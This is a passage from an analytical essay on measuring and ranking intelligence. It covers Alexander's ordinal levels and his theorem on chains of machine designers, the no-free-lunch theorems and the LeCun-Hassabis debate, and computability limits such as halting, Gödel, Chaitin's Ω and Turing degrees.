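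Alexander links these levels to intelligence because finding programs for ever larger ordinals takes pattern recognition, creativity and generalisation. One can write separate programs for ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on, but reaching ω·2 requires seeing the pattern and writing a loop that covers it. Reaching ω² requires seeing a pattern among such loops. Alexander conjectures that each such leap requires more intelligence than the one before. This is plausible for mathematical ability but has little bearing on other abilities, such as finding one's way through a city. Alexander grants that true intelligence probably isn't a total order and compares the measure to an IQ score, which also ranks people who have different strengths.

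This scale has no top either. Every agent of this kind has a computable ordinal as its level, and there is always a larger computable ordinal. No agent can know all the programs that stand for ordinals, because no program can list exactly those programs.

### Why a chain of designers must end

Alexander draws a surprising conclusion about machines that design other machines. Suppose a designer D knows the code of its successor S and also knows that S is truthful, meaning that everything S knows is true. Then D must have a higher level than S. The argument has four steps:

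1. D knows S's code, so D can write a program P that runs S and prints every program that S knows to stand for an ordinal.
2. D knows that S is truthful, so D knows that everything P prints really does stand for an ordinal.
3. By definition, a program that prints only such programs also stands for an ordinal, so D knows that P does.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal above all those that S knows, which is S's level. D knows a program for that ordinal, so D's level is higher.

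For example, if S recognises only the programs for whole numbers, then S has level ω, P stands for ω, and D has level at least ω + 1.

Now suppose S designs a successor under the same conditions, and so on. The level falls with each generation, and ordinals cannot decrease forever, so there can be no infinite chain of such agents in which each knows the next one's code and truthfulness. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the levels measure intelligence. But the theorem sets no maximum length for the chain in advance, because the first step down from ω can land on any whole number.

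Alexander argues that a machine designing an intelligent successor would presumably make it mathematically truthful and know its code. Under these assumptions, no machine could design a more intelligent one. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion" of sufficiently advanced AI.

The assumption about truthfulness is much stronger than it sounds. Alexander cites a result by the logician William Reinhardt that no agent of this kind can know both its own code and its own truthfulness. The simplest way for a machine to make a successor is to copy itself, and the copy is exactly as intelligent as the original. But if the original knows the copy's code, it cannot also know that the copy is truthful, so the assumption fails even in this simplest case. It also fails for today's language models, since developers have a model's complete code but no proof that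 it asserts only truths.

The agents are also heavily idealised. They know every logical consequence of what they know, and they have unlimited time to work it out, cut off from the world. A successor that reached the same facts a million times faster would have the same level as its designer. A successor could also be ultraintelligent in Good's sense and still have a lower level than a slow designer that would recognise one more ordinal given unlimited time. To apply the measure to real machines, Alexander imagines ordering them to state every fact they know in a certain formal language and then cutting off their senses. Machines that refused or made mistakes would get no level.

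A real successor could also learn things after its creation that its designer didn't know. Alexander replies that at any moment the successor has made only finitely many observations, and someone could tell the designer what they were. But the designer would also have to know that the successor's conclusions from them were true, or the second step of the argument fails.

Alexander points out another gap, which is that two machines could each write part of a third and keep their parts secret from each other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem wouldn't apply, and the third machine could have a higher level than both. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with each one the sole parent of the next. The theorem limits which successors a machine can fully vouch for. It is weak evidence that machines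 can't build more capable ones, because they could do so without meeting its conditions.

### Whether real numbers are enough

Alexander's choice of ordinals over real numbers, the numbers on the number line, also affects the measurement claim. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough steps of the same size, however small, will pass any given number.

Levels of intelligence might not fit on the real number line. Alexander imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, while keeping all of them less intelligent than itself. If every significant improvement had to add at least one point to an agent's score, a hundred improvements would add at least 100 points, and a million would add at least a million. The master would need a score above every whole number, and no real number is that large. A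 smaller fixed minimum would lead to the same problem after more improvements.

*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) generalizes this into a theorem. Suppose a collection contains an endless series of things, each significantly less than the next, and something else that none of them equals or significantly exceeds. Then no scale of real numbers can separate every significantly different pair by at least some fixed amount. The running times *n*, *n*², *n*³ and so on, together with 2ⁿ, which grows faster than all of them, form such a collection. So does a series of mathematical theories in which each can prove that the previous one is free of contradictions, together with a stronger theory that can prove this for all of them.

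Real numbers can still keep such a series in the right order. The sub-agents could score 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, with the master at 1. But the gaps then have to shrink. The tenth and eleventh sub-agents would differ by less than one ten-billionth, even though the improvement between them was significant. A bounded measure such as Legg and Hutter's could therefore make important differences near the top look negligible, which is one way Hutter's worry about tiny leads could come true.

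Ordinals keep the order without squeezing the levels together, but they are a poor measure of how far apart two levels are. For example, 0 + ω and 5 + ω both equal ω, so 0 and 5 are equally far below ω. If intelligence needed such a scale, the ranking claim could be true while statements such as "twice as intelligent" had no meaning.

Alexander applies the same objection to the rewards in reinforcement learning, which are usually real numbers. In one example, a red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on every press whose number is a power of two (the first, second, fourth, eighth and so on) and nothing on the others. The agent should keep pressing blue. If the designers replace the infinite reward with a million, pressing red eventually looks better, because after the 2²⁰th press the next blue reward is more than a million presses away. Alexander concludes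 that reinforcement learning with real-number rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, since a general intelligence should be able to attempt tasks with infinitely valuable outcomes. This doesn't follow, because the rewards used in training need not limit what a system can reason about. A machine that earned one point for each correct proof could still learn to prove theorems about infinite ordinals.

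Whether intelligence lacks the Archimedean property is an open question. Alexander calls this plausible but does not prove it, and the answer depends on what counts as a "significant" difference between two minds, which the theorem leaves undefined. Alexander also suggests that this lack might help explain Spearman's finding that test scores correlate less strongly among able people, because measurement errors would obscure the shrinking gaps. But a finite group of people cannot contain an endless series of improvements. If they can be ranked at all, whole numbers can give each rank a score at least one point above the last. The objection applies only to an endless series of levels with something above them all, so it does not affect ordinary test scores, though it may still apply to a single numerical scale for all possible minds.

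## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence?

The no-free-lunch theorems show that when every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods perform equally well on average, and so do all search methods. Some critics of the term "artificial general intelligence" conclude that no mind, human or artificial, can be general. The Legg-Hutter measure, by contrast, gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

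### The theorem for learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared rules that use labelled examples to predict the labels of other inputs. His result depends on the scoring, which counts only predictions about inputs outside the examples. In the simplest version, each wrong label counts as one error. The score is an average over all possible labellings of the inputs, weighted equally.

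The smallest interesting case has three inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions from inputs to labels. A learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and predicts the label of the third. In the table, one learner repeats the second label and the other predicts its opposite.

| Labels of the three inputs | Repeats the second label | Predicts the opposite |
|---|---|---|
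| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Every learner is right in four of the eight cases. The functions form four pairs, and the two functions in each pair agree on the first two inputs and differ on the third. A learner sees the same examples for both functions in a pair, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right about exactly one. The same pairing works for any number of inputs.

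Prediction rules can have the same distribution of mistakes as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history.

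The theorem also covers methods for choosing between learners. In cross-validation, a researcher hides some examples from the learners, checks which learner predicts them best and uses that one. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, contrasts this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the learner that predicts the hidden examples worst. Averaged over all functions, the two methods do equally well on new inputs.

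### The theorem for search

A search method looks for the best option by testing one at a time, as a chemist might test mixtures of drugs. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that all such methods perform equally well on average across every possible assignment of values to options. They assumed finitely many options and values, and did not count repeated tests of the same option or the time a method spends computing which option to test next.

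The eight functions above also illustrate this theorem. Suppose three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1. Any method that never reopens a box finds a 1 in the first box it opens in four of the eight cases, in the second in two, in the third in one, and never in the remaining case. This is true even if the method uses what it has found to choose the next box. Similarly, on average across all possible functions, a method that always climbs towards higher values finds the highest point no faster than one that always descends.

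### What equal weights assume

Giving all eight functions equal weight is the same as tossing a fair coin for each label, so the first two labels carry no information about the third. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. If all sequences of sky colours are equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier description of this assumption as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

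With more inputs, nearly all the functions have no pattern. A labelling of 1,000 inputs is a string of 1,000 bits, and almost no such string can be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. An average over all the functions is therefore almost entirely an average over random noise.

The tie can disappear if simpler functions get more weight. Suppose the two constant functions, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, each have probability 1/4 and the other six each have probability 1/12. The learner that repeats the second label is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and its opposite is right with probability 1/3.

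Unequal weights alone are not enough, however. If 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 each have a probability of 1/2, no method can predict the third label better than chance. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) cites the result that, in search, all methods tie on every measure of performance if and only if reordering a function's values never changes its probability. A world in which neighbouring options tend to have similar values breaks this condition, because 1, 1, 0 is then more likely than 1, 0, 1.

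### How much a preference for simplicity helps

Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner does better than chance if simpler functions get more weight, much as they do in the Legg-Hutter measure. They call this result "extremely weak", partly because a learner also needs suitable examples. In one of their illustrations, the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings, and each is labelled with its first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably choose the simplest rule that fits, "always 0", and get the other eight wrong. Examples chosen at random would almost certainly include both labels.

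Search benefits even less from this weighting. Everitt and colleagues find that some methods beat random search under it, but under weak assumptions no computable method does much better at finding the maximum. One difficulty is that a simple function can still be hard to search. If one option in a million has the value 1 and the rest have 0, testing wrong options gives almost no clue to the right one. But about 20 bits are enough to identify it, so each of the million functions of this kind is fairly simple, and together they keep a noticeable share of the weight.

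Real data seem more favourable to general learners. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) took neural networks designed for images and trained them on tables of data on topics such as airline delays and web page clicks. They arranged each table's columns as pixels, which produced pictures with no meaningful spatial layout. The networks still predicted well on new cases, and their compressed size was small enough to explain much of that success. The language model GPT-3 also gave simpler number sequences a higher probability, and even untrained language models with random settings did the same. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner that prefers simple solutions can handle many kinds of problem.

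Wolpert replies that such results are consistent with the theorems, because those results assume a particular weighting of problems. He says he uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and never meant it as a description of the world. Wolpert and Macready had already written that the problems people face certainly do not all have equal weight. In their view, though, structure in those problems justifies an algorithm only if someone knows the structure and builds it into the algorithm. A brain or a program can still learn well because it happens to suit the world, even if nobody could have proved beforehand that it would.

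Wolpert also points out that the learners tie again when averaged over all possible weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average weights the weightings themselves equally, and that Wolpert has to justify this equal weighting too. They accept a weaker conclusion that needs no average, which is that for every learner that relies on data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. In the three-input case, a learner that repeats the second label fails on 0, 0, 1, while one that predicts the opposite succeeds.

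Every learner must therefore start with some preference among the patterns that fit its data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that neither experience nor evolution can supply the most basic preference, since each works only if the future resembles the past in some way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cautions that "the world is simple" is itself an assumption. It suggests that learning may succeed partly because of how people classify things and collect data about them, which would make success on datasets weaker evidence about the world as a whole.

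Majumdar concludes from the theorems that general learning cannot exist independently of the distribution of tasks. This is correct, but it rules out general intelligence only if "general" means successful across all logically possible tasks, with no assumption about which ones are likely. If all these tasks are weighted equally, a scientist, a worm and a coin are equally good at prediction. This ranks every predictor, but all at the same level, and we cannot infer from it whether a machine could learn everything people can learn in the actual world.

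### LeCun and Hassabis

The theorems came up in a public argument in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's belief in their own generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is specialised.

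Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from, which he took to be the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

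Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines does not fully support his argument. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any program, but discovering a program from examples is a different task. The no-free-lunch theorems concern discovery, where even a universal machine has to favor some programs over others among the many that fit the examples. Hassabis's broader point still holds, because being general in the ordinary sense does not require learning every computable function from limited data.

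### Counting the functions a brain can represent

LeCun answered by counting visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he treated each one as either on or off. A simple visual task, such as detecting a face, then means answering yes or no to every pattern of signals. LeCun calculated that there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks of this kind, and that a brain can represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of them.

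The arithmetic is right. Two fibres have four possible patterns, and a function gives a yes or no for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. Three fibres have eight patterns and 256 functions. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. The limit for the brain comes from 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with 32 bits to describe each. The brain's share of the functions is so small that making the brain a billion times larger would hardly change it. In an older interview on the AI Podcast, *Yann LeCun*, LeCun gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is actually the number of patterns.

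But the count doesn't show that people are specialised in any sense that matters for comparing minds. A machine that takes *B* bits to describe can be in at most 2ᴮ states, so it can represent at most 2ᴮ functions. Even with 10¹⁰⁰ bits, it could represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. By this standard every finite system is "ridiculously specialized", as LeCun said of people in the interview, so the standard can't be used to tell a narrow mind from a broad one.

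Nearly all the functions also lack any regularity, so the shortest description of a typical one is about as long as the full list of its answers, one for each of the 2^1,000,000 patterns. Nobody could state such a task or need it done. A book of a million characters contains about eight million bits, so books of that length could describe only about 2^(8,000,000) tasks. That is far below LeCun's limit for the brain, so his count leaves room for a brain to represent every visual task that such a book could describe, but it doesn't show that a brain can, because the limit is only an upper bound.

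LeCun anticipated part of this objection in the interview, suggesting that people may see no pattern in some things only because they are not built to perceive it. A physicist describes a gas by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and treats the detailed motion of the molecules as heat. That motion could have a strong structure that people cannot notice. This is possible, but the count is no evidence for it, because functions with short descriptions are a tiny minority whether or not people can recognise them.

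LeCun makes a better case for specialisation with a thought experiment in the same interview. He imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random but fixed order. No information is lost, yet he is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mostly connects cells that receive signals from neighbouring points. Describing the new order would take about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, so the task is structured and easy to specify. Nobody has done the experiment, but LeCun identifies a particular task and gives a reason why a brain should find it hard.

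People might still solve the problem with a computer program. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so the program could work out the original order by finding which signals tend to change together. Even if the unaided visual system is highly specialised, people who can write programs and build instruments are much less so.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author propose an alternative to AGI. Their goal is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that even if brains are approximately universal computers, people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

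They also use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. In their version, a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but the multiplication method taught in school works for infinitely many pairs of numbers, and a child has to learn it only once.

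Their practical argument for specialisation is stronger. Training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, which is called negative transfer. They cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to show what focusing on one problem can achieve. They conclude that folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to different AI systems. Whether this is good advice depends on how much the tasks have in common, and experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that seemingly unrelated tasks can share a good deal. A general system could also build a specialist program when it needed one, as people did when they built AlphaFold.

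Replacing generality with adaptability doesn't remove the problem of ranking. Goldfeder and colleagues measure the intelligence they propose by how quickly a system acquires new skills. If one system learns languages faster and another learns laboratory work faster, their order depends on how much each task counts, as it does under Chollet's measure of learning efficiency. The definition refers to tasks that have "utility", but Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave that term undefined, so the definition gives no weights for the tasks. A system's speed also depends on what it already knows, which Chollet's measure is meant to account for.

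Part of the disagreement is about the word "general". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online discussion, quotes LeCun as accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". One participant replies that most people would call such machines AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* arguing that, by reasonable standards, some AI systems already have general intelligence.

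The human part of the new definition needs neither weights nor a single scale, because a system that could learn to beat people at every task they can do would, after enough training, dominate them on all those tasks. Such a system is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, except that Good's machine can already outperform people and this one only has to be able to learn to.

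## What can no machine compute, however intelligent it is?

Even with clear instructions and unlimited time, a machine cannot answer some questions. The best known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Many mathematical questions take this form. For example, a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

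Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. His proof starts by supposing that such a program, H, exists.

1. H receives the text of any program, together with an input, and always replies "stops" or "runs forever", correctly.
2. Someone uses H to write another program, D. D receives the text of a program and asks H what that program does when its input is its own text.
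3. If H replies "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H replies "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now D receives its own text. If H replies that D stops, D runs forever. If H replies that D runs forever, D stops.

H is wrong about D either way, so no such program exists. D depends on H, so a different tester may be right about D. The theorem rules out only a single program that is right about all programs.

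A tester can avoid mistakes by giving no answer when it can't determine the right one. A tester that never makes a mistake must give no answer about its own D, because either answer would be wrong. D then waits forever for a reply, so it runs forever, and the tester has failed to report this. Adding the missing case would make a better tester, but that tester would have a D of its own. Every error-free tester therefore has a better one, so the no-top claim is true for this one task.

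### Recognising an improvement

Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide in every case whether a given program has such a property. For example, no program can always tell whether a change to an agent is an improvement. An agent that never answers anything could be replaced by one that runs some program *p* and, if *p* stops, then does arithmetic correctly. The replacement is an improvement only if *p* stops, so a program that could judge every such change could also solve the halting problem.

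*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) draws this conclusion about self-improving AI, then avoids the difficulty by judging only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) likewise recovers its guarantees by bounding the evaluation and keeping the proposals finite. A machine could also accept only changes it can prove are improvements. It would miss some good changes but could still find others.

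Majumdar argues from Rice's theorem that any computable test for general intelligence must pass some agents that lack it or fail some that have it. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on a machine certifying its own generality. But Majumdar's definition gives the agent a limited budget for each task, so anyone who can sample the tasks can estimate the agent's success rate as accurately as they like by running it on them. Developers can work with such estimates. Majumdar has a better argument against defining general intelligence as the ability to solve any problem. If "any problem" includes the halting problem, no machine qualifies, and if it doesn't, the definition depends on which problems remain.

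A learner has similar difficulty knowing when it has finished learning. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a teacher labels whole numbers by a hidden rule about their last three binary digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) and gets the labels 0, 1 and 1. These labels fit both "exactly one of the last two digits is 1" and "the third digit from the end is 1". Asking about 1 (001) would have distinguished the two rules. If the learner knows that the rule is of this simple type, three well-chosen questions identify it for all whole numbers.

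Lu proves that when arbitrary programs describe the possible rules, no program can always supply a list of questions sufficient to tell the rules apart. This is true even with only two possible rules. Suppose one always answers 0, and the other answers 1 on input *t* if some program *p* has stopped within *t* steps, and 0 otherwise. If *p* eventually stops, a sufficient list must include an input large enough for the two rules to give different answers. Checking their answers on the list would therefore settle whether *p* stops, which no program can do for every *p*.

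### What no theory can prove

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to theories that cover basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory proves only true statements, it cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic.

This version follows from the halting problem, since arithmetic can express statements about programs. A tester could search through all the theory's proofs for a proof that a given program stops or a proof that it never stops. If the theory proves only truths, this tester gives no wrong answers, so it never gives an answer for its own D. D therefore runs forever, but the theory cannot prove that it does.

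In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that this places human minds above machines, since a person can see that D runs forever. But the person can see this only by assuming that the theory proves nothing false, and a machine that made the same assumption could draw the same conclusion. Neither could be sure that all its own beliefs were true.

Gregory Chaitin proved a related theorem in the 1970s about Kolmogorov complexity, K(*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. For every theory of this type, there is a number N such that the theory cannot prove K(*x*) > N for any string *x*. The proof resembles the one that no program can compute K. Suppose a program of about 10,000 bits searches a theory's proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity above a million bits, and then prints that string. No program that short can print such a string, so the theory contains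 no such proof. Yet two million coin tosses will almost certainly produce a string whose complexity is above a million bits, even though the theory cannot prove it.

Chaitin also showed that N is at most the complexity of the theory's axioms plus a constant, and suggested that this complexity somehow measures the theory's power. That would give mathematical knowledge a numerical scale. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) recounts that Michiel van Lambalgen, Don Fallis and Panu Raatikainen all criticised this interpretation. Raatikainen's main objection was that N depends on the reference machine. For any fixed theory, one choice of machine makes N zero, and others make it arbitrarily large.

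Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff accept the mathematics but reply that such machines are unnatural, and that every mathematical model allows some pathological cases. They also cite a later result about statements similar to Chaitin's. As the statements get longer, the proportion that a theory can prove tends to zero, while the proportion that is true stays above some positive level. This shows that unprovable truths are common, but not that N measures strength. A theory's axioms can also become more complex without the theory becoming stronger. For example, adding a million randomly chosen sums as axioms, such as 4,817 + 2,306 = 7,123, would not let the theory prove anything new. Chaitin's theorem is still correct despite these criticisms, but N doesn't work as a scale of strength.

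### Why strong predictors must be complex

Similar reasoning applies to learning. Suppose a predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time and guesses the next. It learns the sequence if it makes no mistakes from some point on. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) constructs, for every computable predictor, a sequence on which every guess is wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess, the same method the evaders use in Hibbard's guessing game. If the predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses the last symbol it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

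A program that generates this sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore have a complexity of about a million bits itself. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even if it starts with a million random symbols.

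Legg also shows that predictors of roughly the required complexity exist. The one Legg describes contains a number, about *n* bits long, that counts the programs of up to *n* bits that produce endless output. No program can compute this number for every *n*. Beyond some value of *n*, which Legg estimates at around 1,000, a formal theory cannot even prove that any particular program learns all sequences up to that complexity. If it could, a short program could search the theory's proofs and find such a predictor, but a predictor this general is too complex for a short program to produce. Legg concludes that no elegant, computable theory of prediction can be highly general, and that the search for powerful predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

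The result has less bearing on practical machines than this suggests. Legg proves that one short program learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, for all *n* beyond some point. At the 100th symbol, that allows about 10³⁰ steps, so the sequences that require a complex predictor are ones that nobody could generate in practice. The short program is also impractical, because it tries every program of up to *n* bits before each guess. Legg notes that the argument still works if complexity includes computing time, so a predictor that must handle more demanding sequences needs more resources. There is therefore no best predictor, and nothing in the argument singles out the human level.

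### Limits that people share

None of these theorems gives people an advantage over machines, unless human brains can do something that no Turing machine can imitate. Nobody has shown that they can, and no person has a method for deciding whether an arbitrary program stops. The theorems also don't put a ceiling near human ability. The speed of light limits both runners and rockets, but a rocket can still be much faster than a runner. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable. On those problems, a machine could be far better than people without coming near any of these limits.

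The theory of computation also provides an argument that no machine could be fundamentally more intelligent than a person. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) starts from the premise that all thinking is computation. A computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other computer, so he concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

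In this view, the step from ape to human crossed a threshold, and there is no similar step above it, so the range of things a mind can think has an upper limit. Chalmers's AI++, as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, could then be that far ahead only in speed, memory or knowledge.

Deutsch bases universality on physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he argues that a program can in principle imitate anything physical objects do, in as much detail as one likes. Quantum computers do not extend what a universal computer can imitate, as Quanta Magazine (2015) explains, but they can imitate some processes much faster.

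In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch divides the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he argues that if extraterrestrials had brains adapted to concepts that people could not grasp, the special part would itself be a computer. An artificial device could calculate the signals that part would send, and people could connect the device to their own brains. On software, he attributes most differences between people to what they have learned and want to learn. For example, most English speakers who never learn Mandarin have brains that could have learned it.

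The software half needs more than the theorem about universal machines. A cheap computer chip with enough external memory is universal too, but nobody would call it as intelligent as a person. Deutsch answers that a thinking program must be able to create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all thinkers do this in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and criticising their guesses. This may be true, but it is a philosophical claim that the universality of computers does not prove.

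The hardware half has its own difficulty, because a truly universal machine has unlimited memory. A contributor to the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* objects that human brains have limited memory, and that nobody can wipe and reload them like a computer. Limited memory can then limit which ideas a person can ever hold in mind. Writing and computers provide more memory, but someone could work through every step of a machine's thoughts on paper without understanding any of them.

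### Equal reach and unequal results

Even if Deutsch is right about what minds can do with unlimited time, they may be able to do much less in a lifetime. Suppose a program takes a trillion steps to produce one word. A person and a computer can both run it, and the computer can finish a sentence, but a person who carried out one step per second would need about 32,000 years for the first word.

Aaronson argues that gaps in running time can be so large that they amount to differences in kind. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible book of that length. Gödel recognized the importance of such gaps in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. A program can always decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols by trying every possible string. If the alphabet has two symbols and *n* = 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings to check. Gödel saw that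 a much faster method would have enormous consequences for mathematics, although it would not change what is computable.

Deutsch accepts part of this, telling Patel that people could not solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. But he argues that people can use whatever technology makes a machine faster. Patel doubts that the speed and memory of human brains are so easy to expand. If a person hands the problem to a fast computer, most of the thinking happens in the computer. To equal the computer, the person would have to be connected to it so closely that they thought faster too, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

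Patel also notes that 21 to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people struggle with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answers that these people have different knowledge and different software, and that they could in principle learn quantum computing. But if universality is compatible with a gap as large as the one between them and Deutsch, who founded quantum computation, it cannot rule out an equally large gap between Deutsch and a machine. Universality supports the claim that human and machine minds have the same reach in principle, but it does not limit the practical advantages that speed, memory and knowledge can bring.

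### A ladder above all computers

The theory of computation contains levels above universality. Turing described them in the late 1930s by imagining a machine with an oracle, a component that instantly and correctly answers every question of one type. An ordinary machine with a halting oracle could decide whether any ordinary program stops. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff show that it could also compute Kolmogorov complexity by listing programs from the shortest upwards, skipping those that never stop, and running the others until one prints the required string.

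But the machine with the halting oracle could not decide halting for programs that use the same oracle. The proof with H and D still works when both programs can consult the oracle. Deciding halting for those programs requires a stronger oracle, which leaves another halting problem unsolved, and so on without end. Each step up is called a Turing jump.

The levels are called Turing degrees. Two oracles have the same degree if a machine with either one could work out the other's answers. One degree is above another if it lets machines decide every yes-or-no problem that the lower one does and at least one more, so the higher degree dominates the lower one over the set of all such problems. All ordinary computers, however fast, have the lowest degree.

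These degrees form only a partial order. In 1954 Stephen Kleene and Emil Post proved that two oracles can be incomparable, meaning that neither can replace the other. The proof builds two infinite lists of yes-or-no answers, A and B, piece by piece, while going through all possible programs. For each program, it picks an undecided answer in A. If some continuation of B would make the program output a prediction for that answer, the proof fixes that part of B and gives A the opposite answer. If no continuation would, the program fails anyway. The proof then does the same with A and B exchanged, so no program can compute A from B or B from A. The levels of computation have no top, but they do not satisfy the ranking claim because some of them are incomparable.

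Chaitin found another endless hierarchy in a single number, Ω. Ω is the probability that a program stops when coin tosses choose its bits one at a time, on a reference machine where no program is the beginning of another. A 10-bit program that stops contributes 2⁻¹⁰, and Ω is the sum of all such contributions. Like Kolmogorov complexity, Ω depends on the reference machine.

The first *n* binary digits of Ω are enough to determine whether any program of up to *n* bits halts. Suppose the digits begin 0.101, so that Ω lies between 0.625 and 0.75. A computer could run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that have halted until the total reached 0.625. Any program of up to three bits still running at that point would never halt, because halting would add at least 0.125 and bring the total to at least 0.75, above Ω. The same method works for any number of digits, although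 the wait grows faster than any computable function of *n*.

Each further digit of Ω therefore gives a little more knowledge about which programs stop, and the digits never run out. Every digit has a definite value, but no program can compute them all. No program much shorter than *n* bits can print even the first *n* digits, and any given formal theory can establish only finitely many. A machine that guessed the next digit would have an even chance of being right. If it guessed 0 and the digit was 1, the growing total would eventually reveal the mistake. If it guessed 1 and the digit was 0, the total would never reach the guessed value, and the machine could never detect the mistake.

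### Self-modification within one layer

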